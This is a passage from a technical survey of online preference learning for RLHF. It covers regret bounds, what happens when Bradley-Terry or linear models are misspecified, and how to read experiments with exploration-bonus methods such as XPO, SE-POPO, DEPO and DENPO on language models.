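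A variant, BENPO, has regret of order d · log(NT/δ)/β, which is logarithmic in T and has no exponential factor. With d = 10, a million candidate preference functions and β = 0.01, this bound, ignoring constants, falls below 1 per round after roughly 27,000 rounds. The improvement over greedy sampling comes from a bonus for uncertainty. However, in every round BENPO has to fit a preference function, solve for the equilibrium and search all possible responses to each prompt for the most informative opponent. That search is infeasible for a language model. Every known algorithm with logarithmic regret in this game has to solve for an equilibrium, and it remains open whether a method that only optimizes a policy can match that regret.

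### What the theorems still assume

Proofs without a hidden reward still need realizability. Greedy sampling and BENPO need a class that contains the true preference function. Because this function takes two responses, it usually requires a richer class than a reward does. In the bilinear model, Θ has about d²/2 unknown entries, whereas a linear reward has d. ENPO instead needs a policy class that contains both the equilibrium and the mirror-descent update of nearly every policy in the class.

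The theorems also assume that each answer is an independent draw from a fixed probability. Annotators can still disagree under this assumption. If every duel goes to a randomly chosen annotator, a response's win probability is the share of annotators who prefer it, even if those shares form a cycle. But if one annotator judges a long run of duels, the answers in that run are correlated, and the learner will be too confident. If tastes change during training, there is no single preference function to learn.

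Finally, the two win probabilities for a pair must add up to one. An annotator who favours whichever response comes first violates this, but showing the responses in random order restores it on average.

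## Proofs about what happens when the preference model is wrong

Except for the results on arbitrary preference tables, all the regret bounds so far assume that the learner's class contains the true reward, preference function or policy. If it does not, the bounds no longer apply, but the algorithms may still work. A smaller body of theory studies when they do and how much regret a wrong model adds. Most of it concerns bandits with numerical rewards, and only a few results cover duels.

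### The step that fails

The optimistic proofs bound each round's regret by how much the reward functions in the confidence set differ on the chosen pair, and this difference shrinks with more duels. The bound holds only while the set contains the true reward function.

Even when the model is wrong, the set of candidate functions still shrinks as data rule out functions. But it shrinks around the function that fits best, and it can lose every function that ranks the best option first. Once that happens, small disagreement among the remaining functions no longer implies small regret, so the regret proof fails. The algorithm becomes confident in the wrong option and has no check that would detect the error.

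Proofs that don't use confidence sets fail at the same step. The proof for XPO, for example, works only because the optimal policy predicts the true probability of every comparison outcome.

### Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to the A, B, C table

No Bradley-Terry rewards fit the earlier table, in which A beats B and C with probability 0.6 each and B beats C with probability 0.95. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. Here they add up to 0.41 + 2.94 = 3.35, but the log-odds of A over C are 0.41. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates this failure from that of a policy class too small to express the reward. A larger network can fix only the second failure.

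Maximum likelihood returns a set of rewards anyway. With many duels and C's reward set to zero, it gives:

| Share of A–B, A–C and B–C duels | Reward of A | Reward of B | Predicted chance that A beats B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | 1.13 | 1.35 | 0.44 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.39 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.41 | 2.94 | 0.07 |

The true chance is 0.6 in every row. When each duel is run equally often, all three predicted win probabilities are wrong by 0.16, and the fit ranks B first. A learner that uses this fit and always plays B loses 0.1 per round in win probability against A. Duels of B against itself yield no information, so the learner never corrects the error.

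The confidence set does not help. If it keeps every function whose total log-loss is within 17 of the minimum (about log(N/δ) for N = 1,000,000 candidates and δ = 0.05), then after roughly 6,000 duels, split equally among the pairs, it no longer contains any function that ranks A at least as high as B.

If the learner requests more A–B duels and the other two pairs stay equally common, the ranking flips to put A first once A–B duels make up more than 47% of the total. This happens because maximum likelihood sets the rewards so that each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, the option with more wins must have the higher reward, so the fit ranks options by Borda score. If both options in every duel are drawn independently from some distribution q, the fit ranks options by their win rate against an opponent drawn from q. In this table,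 B comes first if C has more than a 22% chance of being drawn from q, and A does otherwise.

The fitted reward therefore depends on which pairs the learner queries, so exploration changes the target as well as the speed of learning. In online RLHF, those pairs depend on how the algorithm chooses the opponent. XPO takes one response of each pair from the reference policy. If that policy nearly always generates C, the data resemble the last row of the table, and the model gives B a 93% chance of beating A. Li and Yan's algorithm draws its pairs from two successive policies. Once those policies have mostly stopped generating C, nearly all the informative duels are between A and B, and the fit moves towards A. Neither paper analyses this case, since both assume Bradley-Terry preferences.

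The size of the KL penalty, β, affects whether a learner recovers. Suppose the learner fits its model to 1,000 duels of each pair and then draws both responses from the optimal policy for its current fit, with a uniform reference policy. At β = 0.1, this policy plays A about 10% of the time, so A–B duels accumulate and A moves into first place after about 2,300 more rounds. At β = 0.01, the policy plays A about once in five billion draws, and the learner stays with B.

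Even with a fixed set of duels, the answer depends on the fitting method. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define Bradley-Terry scores as the least-squares fit to the log-odds, with equal weight on every pair. For this table, that puts B ahead of A by 0.58, compared with 0.22 under maximum likelihood. They suggest choosing the target in advance, as a known function of the win probabilities, so that it doesn't depend on how often each pair meets. Their estimator also gives valid confidence intervals when the win probabilities come from a machine learning model.

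Someone still has to choose the function, and the choice can change which option comes first. Borda scores put B first. Rank centrality puts A first, with scores of 0.41 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.23 for C. Each score is the share of time a hypothetical rater would spend on that option if they kept switching between options, more often towards the preferred ones. The method of Frauen and colleagues is for ranking language models on leaderboards and has no regret bound.

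### Populations with mixed tastes

A group can produce this table even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose 57% of the members rank the options A, B, C, 3% rank them A, C, B, 38% rank them B, C, A, and 2% rank them C, B, A. If a randomly chosen member judges each duel, the win probabilities are exactly those in the table. In this group, 60% rank A first and the other 40% rank it last, while 97% rank B first or second.

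The Bradley-Terry model can fail for a group even when it holds for every individual, because an average of several σ curves is usually not a σ curve. Siththaranjan and co-authors (2023) proved that when annotators differ in ways the learner cannot observe, a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda score. This result depends on comparing all pairs equally often, as the A, B, C table shows.

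Borda scores may be a reasonable thing to learn here. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, the average reward is 1.35 for B and 1.2 for A, so the Borda winner is the best option on average. But if the people who rank A first value it at 10 instead of 2, A's average reward is 6 and A is the best option on average. If people always choose the option they prefer, the duels have the same win probabilities in both cases.

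In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) also credit Qin and co-authors with showing that comparisons of two responses cannot identify annotators' types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. For example, suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every duel is then even, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second, but no number of duels with random annotators can tell the two populations apart. Asking each annotator for a full ranking would distinguish them immediately.

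*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) extends the problem to people who have no clear preference but must pick an answer. A 60% win rate for A over B has at least three explanations:

- 60% of people always prefer A, and the rest always prefer B.
- Everyone picks A 60% of the time.
- 20% always prefer A, and the rest have no preference and choose at random.

Anonymous answers look identical in all three cases, so a better estimator cannot tell the cases apart. Asking the same person the question twice would help, because the two answers would agree 100% of the time in the first case, 52% in the second and 60% in the third. The paper considers this as one of several alternatives.

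Gölz and co-authors (2025) worked out how much this missing information can reduce average welfare. In their model, each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average reward any policy could achieve to the average reward of the learned policy. The lowest distortion a method can guarantee is about R_max/2, where R_max is the reward range.

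A small example shows where this limit comes from. Suppose R_max is 10 and there are many options. For 4.8% of people, option A is worth 10 and everything else is worth nothing. For the other 95.2%, A is worth nothing and every other option is worth 0.1. A's supporters choose it almost every time, while everyone else chooses the other option only 52.5% of the time, so A wins exactly half of its duels. Duels between any two other options are also even. A therefore can't be identified from the pooled data, and a random guess will almost certainly miss it. But A's average reward is 0.48, 5 times the others' 0.095.

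Nash learning from human feedback, the game between two policies, achieves this limit. Gölz and co-authors prove that RLHF and DPO can have a distortion of about R_max even without a KL constraint. With a KL constraint, their distortion can be exponential in R_max or even unbounded, depending on how developers sample the comparison pairs. A regret bound does not remove this distortion, because it only guarantees how fast the learner approaches its target.

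### Wrong models in bandits with numerical rewards

The theorems below assume that the learner sees a numerical score for each option it tries, and the problem with adaptive sampling also occurs in this setting. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an example with two actions and a context x between 0 and 1. The "risky" action gives a reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The "safe" action gives an average reward of 0.5 for every x. The learner wrongly assumes that each action's reward is a straight-line function of x.

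If the data cover all contexts equally, the best linear fit to the risky action's reward is 1.5x − 0.25. This line crosses 0.5 at the correct point, so the model leads to the right decisions even though it is wrong. LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, gets close to this line after a few hundred observations. It then takes the risky action mostly where its reward is high, which flattens the line, and regret per round starts to rise again. In the extreme case where all the data come from the optimal policy, every recorded reward for the risky action is about 1, so the fitted line recommends that action everywhere and regret is 0.25 per round.

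A smaller misfit is not always safer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues can make the average error of the best model as small as they like and still have LinUCB's confidence intervals close in on a policy with high regret. Their remedy, Epsilon-FALCON, ties the fit to data that do not depend on the learner's own choices:

1. For a fixed fraction of each epoch, choose actions uniformly at random.
2. For the rest of the epoch, favour actions with high predicted rewards.
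3. Refit the model to the data from step 2, but allow only functions that also fit the random data nearly as well as possible.

Regret then exceeds the usual bound by at most T times a function of the best model's mean squared error. This keeps the target stable but doesn't make it correct. In the A, B, C table, fitting the model to random duels would keep the learner choosing B.

A single option whose reward doesn't fit the model can cause linear regret. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, prove this for every algorithm that has regret of order d√T whenever rewards are linear in d features. In a linear problem with about √T options, nearly all of them clearly suboptimal, low regret allows only about √T plays of suboptimal options in total, so the algorithm plays at least one of them only a few times, however large T is. If that option's reward were instead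 high enough to make it the best, those few plays would be unlikely to reveal the difference, so the algorithm would keep choosing other options and incur constant regret per round.

The algorithm fails because it generalizes enough to rule out options it has barely tried, which is also what makes a linear model useful. The argument does not seem to depend on numerical scores, so it should carry over to linear dueling bandits, although Ghosh and colleagues do not study duels.

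A proposed safeguard handles the case where most options deviate from the linear model. The learner samples d + 1 options and tests whether a linear function fits them. If none does, it switches to an ordinary bandit algorithm with regret of order √(KT) for K options. The test would usually miss a single option that deviates from the model.

The added regret is smaller if the model's error is small on every option. Let ζ be the largest error of the best linear model on any option. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, cite earlier work for an upper bound on regret of order d√T + ζ√d·T, and a lower bound showing that a term of order ζT is unavoidable. Ignoring constant factors, for d = 10 and ζ = 0.01, the upper bound's linear term adds about 0.03 regret per round and exceeds the other term after 100,000 rounds.

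A wrong model can still be the better choice when the number of rounds is limited. With K = 10,000 options, a learner that ignores the features has regret of order √(KT) = 100√T over T rounds. If we ignore constants, the linear model's bound is lower for about the first 8 million rounds.

With a KL penalty, the cost depends on the square of the misfit. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, prove that KL-regularized regret is at most of order

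η · ( d · log(NT/δ) + ζ²T ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is a version of the eluder dimension. Their algorithm, MR-KL-UCB, fits a reward function by least squares, adds an uncertainty bonus plus ζ, and plays the optimal policy for the result. Adding ζ repairs the broken step, because it makes the optimistic estimate at least as high as the true reward again. The price is the term that grows with T.

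That term is small only if the misfit is small compared with β. For ζ = 0.01, it is 0.001 per round at β = 0.1 and 0.01 per round at β = 0.01. The optimal policy for a reward function that is wrong by at most ζ never has regret above 2ζ per round, so the squared form improves on this bound only when ζ is below 2β. For tasks with H steps, the misfit term also grows by a factor of H³, which is 1,000 for ten steps.

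The algorithm needs ζ as an input. If ζ is unknown, the user has to run versions with different guesses and choose among them, which adds to the regret. Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work, so the bound does not yet cover RLHF with comparisons.

### When a wrong model does no harm

These lower bounds describe the worst case, and some badly wrong models lead to no lasting regret. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example with two options whose rewards are 20 and 18. The learner assumes the rewards are 3θ and θ for some unknown θ. No value of θ fits both options, and the best one is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap between the two rewards. But every least-squares estimate of θ lies between 6.7 and 18, whatever mixture of the two options the learner has tried. These estimates are all positive, so the learner always ranks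 the better option first.

If the rewards were −18 and −20 instead, the gap would be the same, but θ would always be negative and the learner would always choose the worse option. The size of the misfit therefore poorly predicts how badly the learner will choose.

The general condition is that the fitted model ranks the best option first, whatever mixture of options it is fitted to. Under this condition, Banerjee and Gopalan prove regret of order √T for unmodified LinUCB and for ε-greedy, which in round t plays a random option with probability 1/√t and otherwise plays the option it currently estimates to be best. Only finitely many fits need checking, namely the exact fits to each set of d options with linearly independent features, because every other fit is a weighted average of those.

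Their theorem is for numerical rewards, but the A, B, C table allows a similar check of whether the Bradley-Terry fit keeps A on top for every mixture of duels. The table fails this check because A–C and B–C duels alone put B first. If B instead beat C between 50% and 60% of the time, and so no more often than A does, no mixture of duels could make the fit rank another option above A, even though the model would still be wrong. This condition is close to the strong transitivity that Interleaved Filter requires.

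Liu and colleagues consider a model whose error on each option is at most ρ times that option's shortfall from the best one. The model is therefore exact for the best option but can be far off for very bad ones. Over the data collected so far, the model's error adds up to at most ρ times the regret. As long as regret is low, this error is small enough that the confidence set still contains the closest linear function, which in turn keeps regret low. Regret is then of order √T.

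The tolerance is small, however. For d = 10, the theorem for an algorithm that eliminates options in phases allows ρ up to 0.02. The theorem for LinUCB allows ρ up to about 0.004 over a million rounds when the other constants are set to one.

*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) explains this case by treating a learner with a wrong linear model as one with a correct model whose scores someone has altered, since both see the same data. If the alterations to the options it plays add up to C, a robust algorithm has regret R of order at most d√T + dC. In this case C is at most ρ times the true regret, which gives roughly R ≤ d√T + dρR, and therefore R ≤ 2d√T when dρ is at most one half.

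This simple argument works only when ρ is below about 1/d. The same paper gives a specialized algorithm that tolerates ρ up to about 1/√d and proves that, up to logarithmic factors, sublinear regret is impossible above that level. An earlier conjecture was that an algorithm could tolerate a constant ρ in any dimension.

The earlier example of annotators who press the wrong button in 5% of duels has exactly this form. An option that should win with probability p wins with probability 0.05 + 0.9p, so its margin over one half is 10% smaller than the Bradley-Terry model predicts, whatever the reward gap. The model remains correct for evenly matched pairs, and the best option stays the best. The bounds for linear rewards do not cover this case, because ρ = 0.1 is too large for d = 10 and the bounds assume numerical scores. But guarantees for arbitrary preference tables, such as Versatile-DB's,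 apply unchanged, since they only require the margins to have the right sign.

### Corrupted and biased comparisons

Some dueling-bandit theory covers corrupted answers. *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (Kirschner and Krause, 2021) cites work by Agarwal et al. (2021) on a finite set of options. Versatile-DB's regret bound rises by twice the total corruption C, so reversing one answer in a hundred over a million duels raises it by at most 20,000.

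These bounds protect against occasional errors. If errors continue at a constant rate, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. Only departures from a fixed preference table count as tampering here, so a fixed table that no reward function fits adds nothing to Versatile-DB's regret bound, provided the table has a Condorcet winner.

Comparisons can also remove certain errors completely. Kirschner and Krause study a learner whose scores contain an unknown bias that changes over time. A rater might become stricter during the day, or a measuring device might adjust its own range. The bias can be present in every round, and an adversary may choose it, but it must not depend on the option the learner is currently testing.

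The learner can handle biased scores by turning them into comparisons. It picks two options, tests them in random order, and subtracts the second option's score from the first's. A constant bias cancels. If the bias changes between the two tests, the random order makes the effect of the change average to zero, so it only adds noise. A single test is enough if the learner can tolerate more noise. It picks one of the two options at random, doubles the score, and reverses the sign if it picked the second option. The result also equals the difference between the two rewards on average.

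The learner then chooses pairs by information-directed sampling, which weighs a pair's estimated regret against the information gained by testing it. Regret is sublinear even though every score is biased, whereas the bounds for general corruption grow with the total bias. The bias can also represent a changing context that the learner does not observe, as long as the context shifts all rewards equally.

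This result supports asking people to compare items rather than score them. A constant offset between raters, like the one between the experts who scored aesthetic quality, cancels out when the same person judges both items. But comparisons don't remove a bias that raters share about the answers themselves, such as a preference for long ones.

The guarantee also assumes realizability, meaning that the reward has a bounded norm under a known kernel, and it requires the average answer to equal the difference in rewards. Yes-or-no answers meet this second condition only if the win probability increases linearly with that difference, which it does not in the Bradley-Terry model. Kirschner and Krause's claim to the first efficient kernel algorithm for duels with a regret bound is therefore compatible with the later claim for POP-BO, which concerns Bradley-Terry answers.

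### A claimed jump in sample complexity

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), makes a much stronger claim about the number of random duels needed to rank K options whose rewards differ by at least Δ. If the Bradley-Terry model is exact, this number is of order K log K/Δ². According to the thesis, any misfit ζ in the win probabilities, however small, raises it to at least the order of K²/ζ². The number would then grow to infinity as the misfit shrinks to zero.

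The proof sketch does not support this. In the sketch, the information in a useful duel is at most a multiple of Δ²/ζ², and only a fraction 4/K of duels are useful. The learner needs information of order K. Dividing that by the average information per duel gives a requirement of order K²ζ²/Δ² duels, which shrinks to zero as the misfit does, instead of growing.

A more general argument rules out the jump. A misfit of ζ changes the probability of each answer by at most ζ, so over n duels it raises a procedure's chance of failure by at most nζ. A very small misfit is therefore a serious problem only in runs long enough for nζ to be large. In Guo's simulation with 500 options, 19,412 duels were enough when the model was exact. With a misfit of one in ten million, the same procedure would fail at most 0.2 percentage points more often, while K²/ζ² would be 2.5 × 10^19 duels.

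## Experiments with simulated judges and with people

Most tests of these algorithms use simulated judges instead of people. Researchers either generate the answers from a Bradley-Terry model with a reward function they chose, or use another language model as the judge. In the first case, they know the true reward and can compute regret exactly, but the main assumption of the theorems holds by construction.

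### Answers drawn from the Bradley-Terry model

Kayal and colleagues tested MR-LPF, which removes poor options in rounds, against MaxMinLCB, which uses every past answer to choose the next pair. Three of the four reward functions were random smooth curves, each generated with a different kernel. The learner used the matching kernel each time, so realizability held. The fourth was the Ackley function, a popular test for optimizers because it has many local optima.

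Their last test looks more like an application. It uses Yelp reviews of 275 restaurants in Philadelphia by 20 people, and the learner has to find a restaurant that one of these people would like. The answers are still simulated. The hidden reward is the person's star ratings, rescaled to run from −3 to 3. One extra star adds 1.5 to the reward, so a five-star restaurant beats a four-star one 82% of the time. The dataset has only 2,563 reviews for 5,500 combinations of person and restaurant, and predictions based on other ratings fill the gaps, so more than half of the "true" reward is itself estimated. At ten seconds per duel, a real diner would need more than five hours to complete the 2,000 duels in each run. The Yelp test adds a reward that was not generated from the learner's kernel, so realizability may fail.

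Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP, which chooses both options in one step, on linear, kernel and neural-network problems.

| Algorithm and reward | Options | Duels per run | Runs | Baselines | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR-LPF, random smooth curves | Interval from 0 to 1 | 300 | 60 | MaxMinLCB | Lower |
| MR-LPF, Ackley function | Interval from −5 to 5 | 2,000 | 60 | MaxMinLCB | Lower |
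| MR-LPF, Yelp ratings | 275 | 2,000 | 60 | MaxMinLCB | Lower |
| GINOP, linear in ten features | 30 | 2,000 | 20 | Three linear algorithms | Lower |
| GINOP, Ackley function | 30 | 2,000 | 20 | POP-BO, MaxMinLCB, MR-LPF | Similar to MR-LPF, lower than the others |
| GINOP, cosine function | 30 | 2,000 | 20 | Two neural dueling bandits | Lower |

The Ackley test is the most useful for comparing ways of choosing pairs, because it included all four kernel algorithms. The two whose leading regret terms don't contain κ did best. Ben Yahmed and colleagues attribute their better results to this difference, which is plausible because the other algorithms use κ to set their confidence widths and therefore explore for longer. With only 30 options, an algorithm for arbitrary preference tables would also have been a natural baseline, but the test didn't include one.

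These simulations support the ranking of the algorithms, but they do not test the growth rates in the theorems. MR-LPF's average regret stays roughly level within a round and drops sharply when the round ends. A run of 2,000 duels has just four rounds, of 45, 300, 775 and 880 duels, so the curve has only a few steps. Since the round lengths depend on the planned number of duels, T, estimating the exponent of the growth rate would take separate runs with many values of T.

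GINOP's runs are also too short for the √T term to dominate its regret bound. With ten features and 2,000 duels, d√T reaches only about 450, while the other term, κd³, is at least 4,000, since κ is at least 4. Ben Yahmed and colleagues likewise say that the √T shape of their baselines' regret would become visible only over considerably longer runs.

The version of MR-LPF that did well also removes options much more readily than the one in the theorem. The theorem requires MR-LPF to multiply the uncertainty by at least 74 in the first round and at least 9 afterwards when deciding which options to remove (for the Yelp ratings, with a 5% allowed chance of failure). Kayal and colleagues tried five multipliers between 0.01 and 2 and used 0.1, which worked best. With the theorem's value, MR-LPF could not have removed any restaurants after the 45 duels of the first round. They tuned MaxMinLCB in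 the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the guarantee doesn't cover either algorithm as tested.

Wu and colleagues found in simulations that greedy sampling was statistically comparable to optimistic methods, both with and without a hidden reward. They tested it only under strong KL penalties.

### Another model as the judge

Most tests on language models have started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and run three iterations. In each iteration, the model answers thousands of prompts, another neural network acts as the judge and labels pairs of answers, and training updates the model.

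Xie and colleagues ran the first test of XPO this way, with 20,000 prompts per iteration and one pair of answers per prompt, or about 60,000 comparisons in total. Their baseline was the same procedure without the exploration bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a stronger model to judge answers to 805 prompts and corrects for length, XPO had a win rate of 29.4%, against 27.3% for the baseline. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the figures were 27.2% and 24.9%. XPO had been slightly behind on both benchmarks after the first iteration.

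Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 or 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead. The difference was larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the baseline's score fell by 4.9 points between the first and third iterations and XPO's fell by 0.6.

It is not clear that the bonus caused any of this. At the start of training, raising the log-probability of a preferred response by one unit lowers the DPO loss by about β/2, or 0.05. The same shift changes the bonus by only 0.00001, which is 5,000 times less. The theorem's formula also gives a tiny weight, about 0.00005 for R_max = 1, a coverability of 10 and a million policies, leaving out a constant. In theory a tiny bonus is enough, because the theory assumes a perfect optimizer and the bonus only has to choose between policies that fit the data equally well. In practice, two passes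 over the data with a small learning rate may not be enough for such a small bonus to matter. In the third iteration the weight was zero, so any benefit by then had to come from data collected earlier or from a better starting policy.

The test also used β = 0.1. At that value, online DPO's guaranteed failure in Xie's example lasts fewer than two rounds, so the test was unlikely to reproduce it.

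Chen and colleagues compared SE-POPO, which updates the opponent at intervals, with both XPO and iterative DPO. They report these results after three iterations, without error bars:

| Measure | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate on held-out prompts, same judge as in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, same judge as in training | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
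| AlpacaEval 2, with the benchmark's own judge | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Average length of an answer on AlpacaEval 2 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

The first two rows are closest to what the theorems describe, since the learner is supposed to satisfy the judge that trained it. In those rows, SE-POPO leads DPO by about one point. Further iterations made far more difference, with DPO alone rising from 62.4% to 72.4% on held-out prompts between the first and third iterations.

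SE-POPO's advantage is largest in the third row, where a different model is the judge and no theorem applies. Chen and colleagues argue that such benchmarks reveal little about how well an algorithm works in practice, because the judge rarely changes between training and use. With 805 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives each win rate a standard error of up to about 1.7 points, so the gap between SE-POPO and XPO is modest. XPO leads DPO by 2.1 points, close to the 2.0 points in Xie's test. Both tests, which used different judges, show a small benefit from XPO, though neither is convincing alone.

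Some of the benefit may come from longer answers. Chen and colleagues point out that lowering the probability of the opponent's responses, as both bonuses do, tends to make the model write more. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, but the results in the first two rows of the table are uncorrected.

### Testing a bonus that tracks past comparisons

Zhang and colleagues used the same prompts and judge to test DEPO, whose bonus is larger for unfamiliar kinds of pairs. DEPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 win rate, at 41.6% ± 0.6, compared with 40.1% ± 0.7 for POPO, the subroutine of SE-POPO. On held-out prompts with the training judge, DEPO's win rate was 74.1% ± 0.5 and POPO's was 73.2% ± 0.5.

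These results are probably not an independent replication of Chen's. For the first two iterations, the average rewards of all three baselines on both sets of prompts (twelve figures) match Chen's table to two decimal places. Zhang and colleagues report margins of 0.10 to 0.37 for these figures, and separate training runs with that much variation would almost never agree so closely. Their test of a fixed weak opponent also repeats Chen's figures. The average rewards they give for DEPO with the reference model as opponent, −4.09 and then −2.63, both appear in Chen's earlier test of plain DPO. The evidence that a weak opponent holds back real language models may therefore come from one set of runs instead of two.

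DEPO's results also depend on the weight of its bonus. Its average reward on held-out prompts was −1.94 at the default weight, −3.89 at a tenth of that weight, and −3.54 at twice the default. Plain DPO, which has no bonus, scored −2.36. It is hard to see why a weak bonus would do so much worse than none, which suggests that something other than exploration varied between these runs. Changing β between 0.01 and 0.1 made little difference, with win rates on AlpacaEval prompts between 92.1% and 92.8%.

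The most interesting part of the paper is an experiment on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, because no neural network supplied the labels. A program won its duel if it passed more test cases, and ties went to the program with fewer errors. The starting model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and the table gives the percentage of held-out problems each model solved on the first attempt.

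| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

XPO and POPO again beat DPO by less than a point, while DEPO gained four to five points on easy and medium problems. The table has no error margins, and the untrained model oddly solves more hard problems than medium ones. Still, passing tests is a more objective measure than another model's approval, and the result is worth replicating.

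### Exploration in the game between two policies

Nan and colleagues tested DENPO, a practical variant of ENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 20,000 prompts in each of three iterations. They trained every configuration three times, and their margins are standard deviations between those training runs. The main baseline was INPO, which has no deliberate exploration. They tried four step sizes for both methods, doubling the size each time.

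| Step size, relative to the default | INPO | DENPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.7 ± 0.4 | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| 2 | 52.1 ± 2.6 | 52.6 ± 3.1 |
| 4 | 46.3 ± 2.9 | 57.6 ± 2.9 |
| 8 | 30.2 ± 2.4 | 58.3 ± 1.0 |

The figures are AlpacaEval 2 win rates with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The untrained model scored 34.8, so INPO at the largest step size made the model worse. At the default step size, INPO was slightly ahead of DENPO on all four of the paper's measures. DENPO's best setting beat INPO's best by 4.6 points on this measure, by 2.1 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and by 4.3 points on Arena-Hard. With three runs of each, the first difference is well beyond what chance would explain, and the other two are a little over twice their standard errors.

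Nan and colleagues attribute the gain to both stabilization and active exploration. Stabilization could explain most of it, because DENPO adds a term that keeps the policy close to its own recent responses, and the advantage appears only where INPO becomes unstable. The two largest steps also had a smaller β, and the methods built their training pairs differently. INPO drew eight responses per prompt and kept the 70% of pairs with the largest reward margins, while DENPO drew two and kept every pair. Selecting pairs by margin requires numerical scores, which a person comparing two responses would not provide.

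At the default β of 0.0025, INPO raised the win rate by 19 points in three iterations, even though the paper's lower bound allows it to fail for roughly 10^43 samples. These results are consistent because a lower bound can be proved from a single bad example, which ordinary prompts evidently do not resemble. An instruction-tuned model already produces decent answers often enough for a judge to find and reward them.

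The experiment also tested XPO, this time with half of its responses drawn from the reference policy, as its theorem requires. It reached 47.1 ± 1.5, well below INPO's best. This is consistent with the argument that duels against a fixed weak opponent are uninformative, but it is weak evidence because the methods differ in many other ways.

### What a scalar judge leaves untested

The judges in the SE-POPO, DEPO and DENPO tests were reward models, which give each answer a single score. If the winner is drawn at random with probability σ(difference in scores), the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. If the higher score always wins, the model holds only in the limit of very large rewards, but preferences still come from a hidden reward and cannot form a cycle. The same is true when the judge prefers the answer that passes more test cases.

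This matters most for DENPO. It uses a game between two policies to handle preferences that no single reward describes, but the judge used in training cannot express such preferences. The results show that the method can work as an optimizer, but not that it handles cyclic preferences. Xie and colleagues used a pairwise preference model, which compares two answers directly and so need not follow Bradley-Terry. Of these tests on language models, only theirs used labels that could have departed from a hidden reward, and the experiment did not study any such departure.

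With a scalar judge, the reward is known, so researchers can compute a policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy, which together give J(π). They can therefore measure the difference between two algorithms' KL-regularized regrets, because the best possible J, which is unknown, cancels in the subtraction. The main results of these tests include win rates and sometimes average rewards, but not the KL divergences needed for this calculation.

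### From the theorem to the training run

The algorithms that researchers train with are simplified versions of the ones in the proofs.

| Algorithm | In the theorem | In the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XPO (original test) | One response from the reference policy, and a bonus in every round | Both responses from the current policy, and no bonus in the last of three iterations |
| SE-POPO | A bonus that needs new responses from every candidate policy | Only the part of the bonus that uses the opponent's responses |
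| ENPO | An exact search for the most informative explorer, and about t³ comparisons in round t | A cheap substitute for the search, with two responses per prompt and four more to compare them with |
| DEPO | A confidence width that guarantees optimism | A width rescaled so that the typical bonus stays constant |

Chen and colleagues first tried to keep SE-POPO's full bonus by reweighting old responses instead of generating new ones. This performed very poorly because the weights varied too much when the new policy differed from the old one. They suspect the full bonus would have limited the growth in answer length, since the part they left out pushes towards shorter answers.

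Large batches are a smaller problem, since XPO's guarantee allows them. But three updates are too few to distinguish √T regret from log T regret, or even to show that regret is sublinear. The tests also used far fewer duels than the theorems require. XPO's test used 60,000, while its theorem requires about 3 million even for a narrow range of rewards.

The language-model tests are therefore best read as tests of training recipes that the theory inspired. They provide some evidence that adding an exploration bonus improves chat benchmark scores by a point or two, but they do not establish that the bonus helps by finding good responses the model would otherwise have missed, which is its purpose. A direct test would plant a rare but clearly better kind of answer, lower β until the theory predicts difficulty, and record how many duels each method takes to discover that answer.

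### Choosing a walking gait

Real users' preferences do not come from a known formula. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2020) tuned the gait of a lower-body exoskeleton, a motorized frame that moves the wearer's legs. Comfort is hard to score, so the wearer tells their algorithm, CoSpar, which of two trials was better and can also suggest improvements. CoSpar performed competitively in simulation and, in trials with people, consistently found gait settings that the users preferred.

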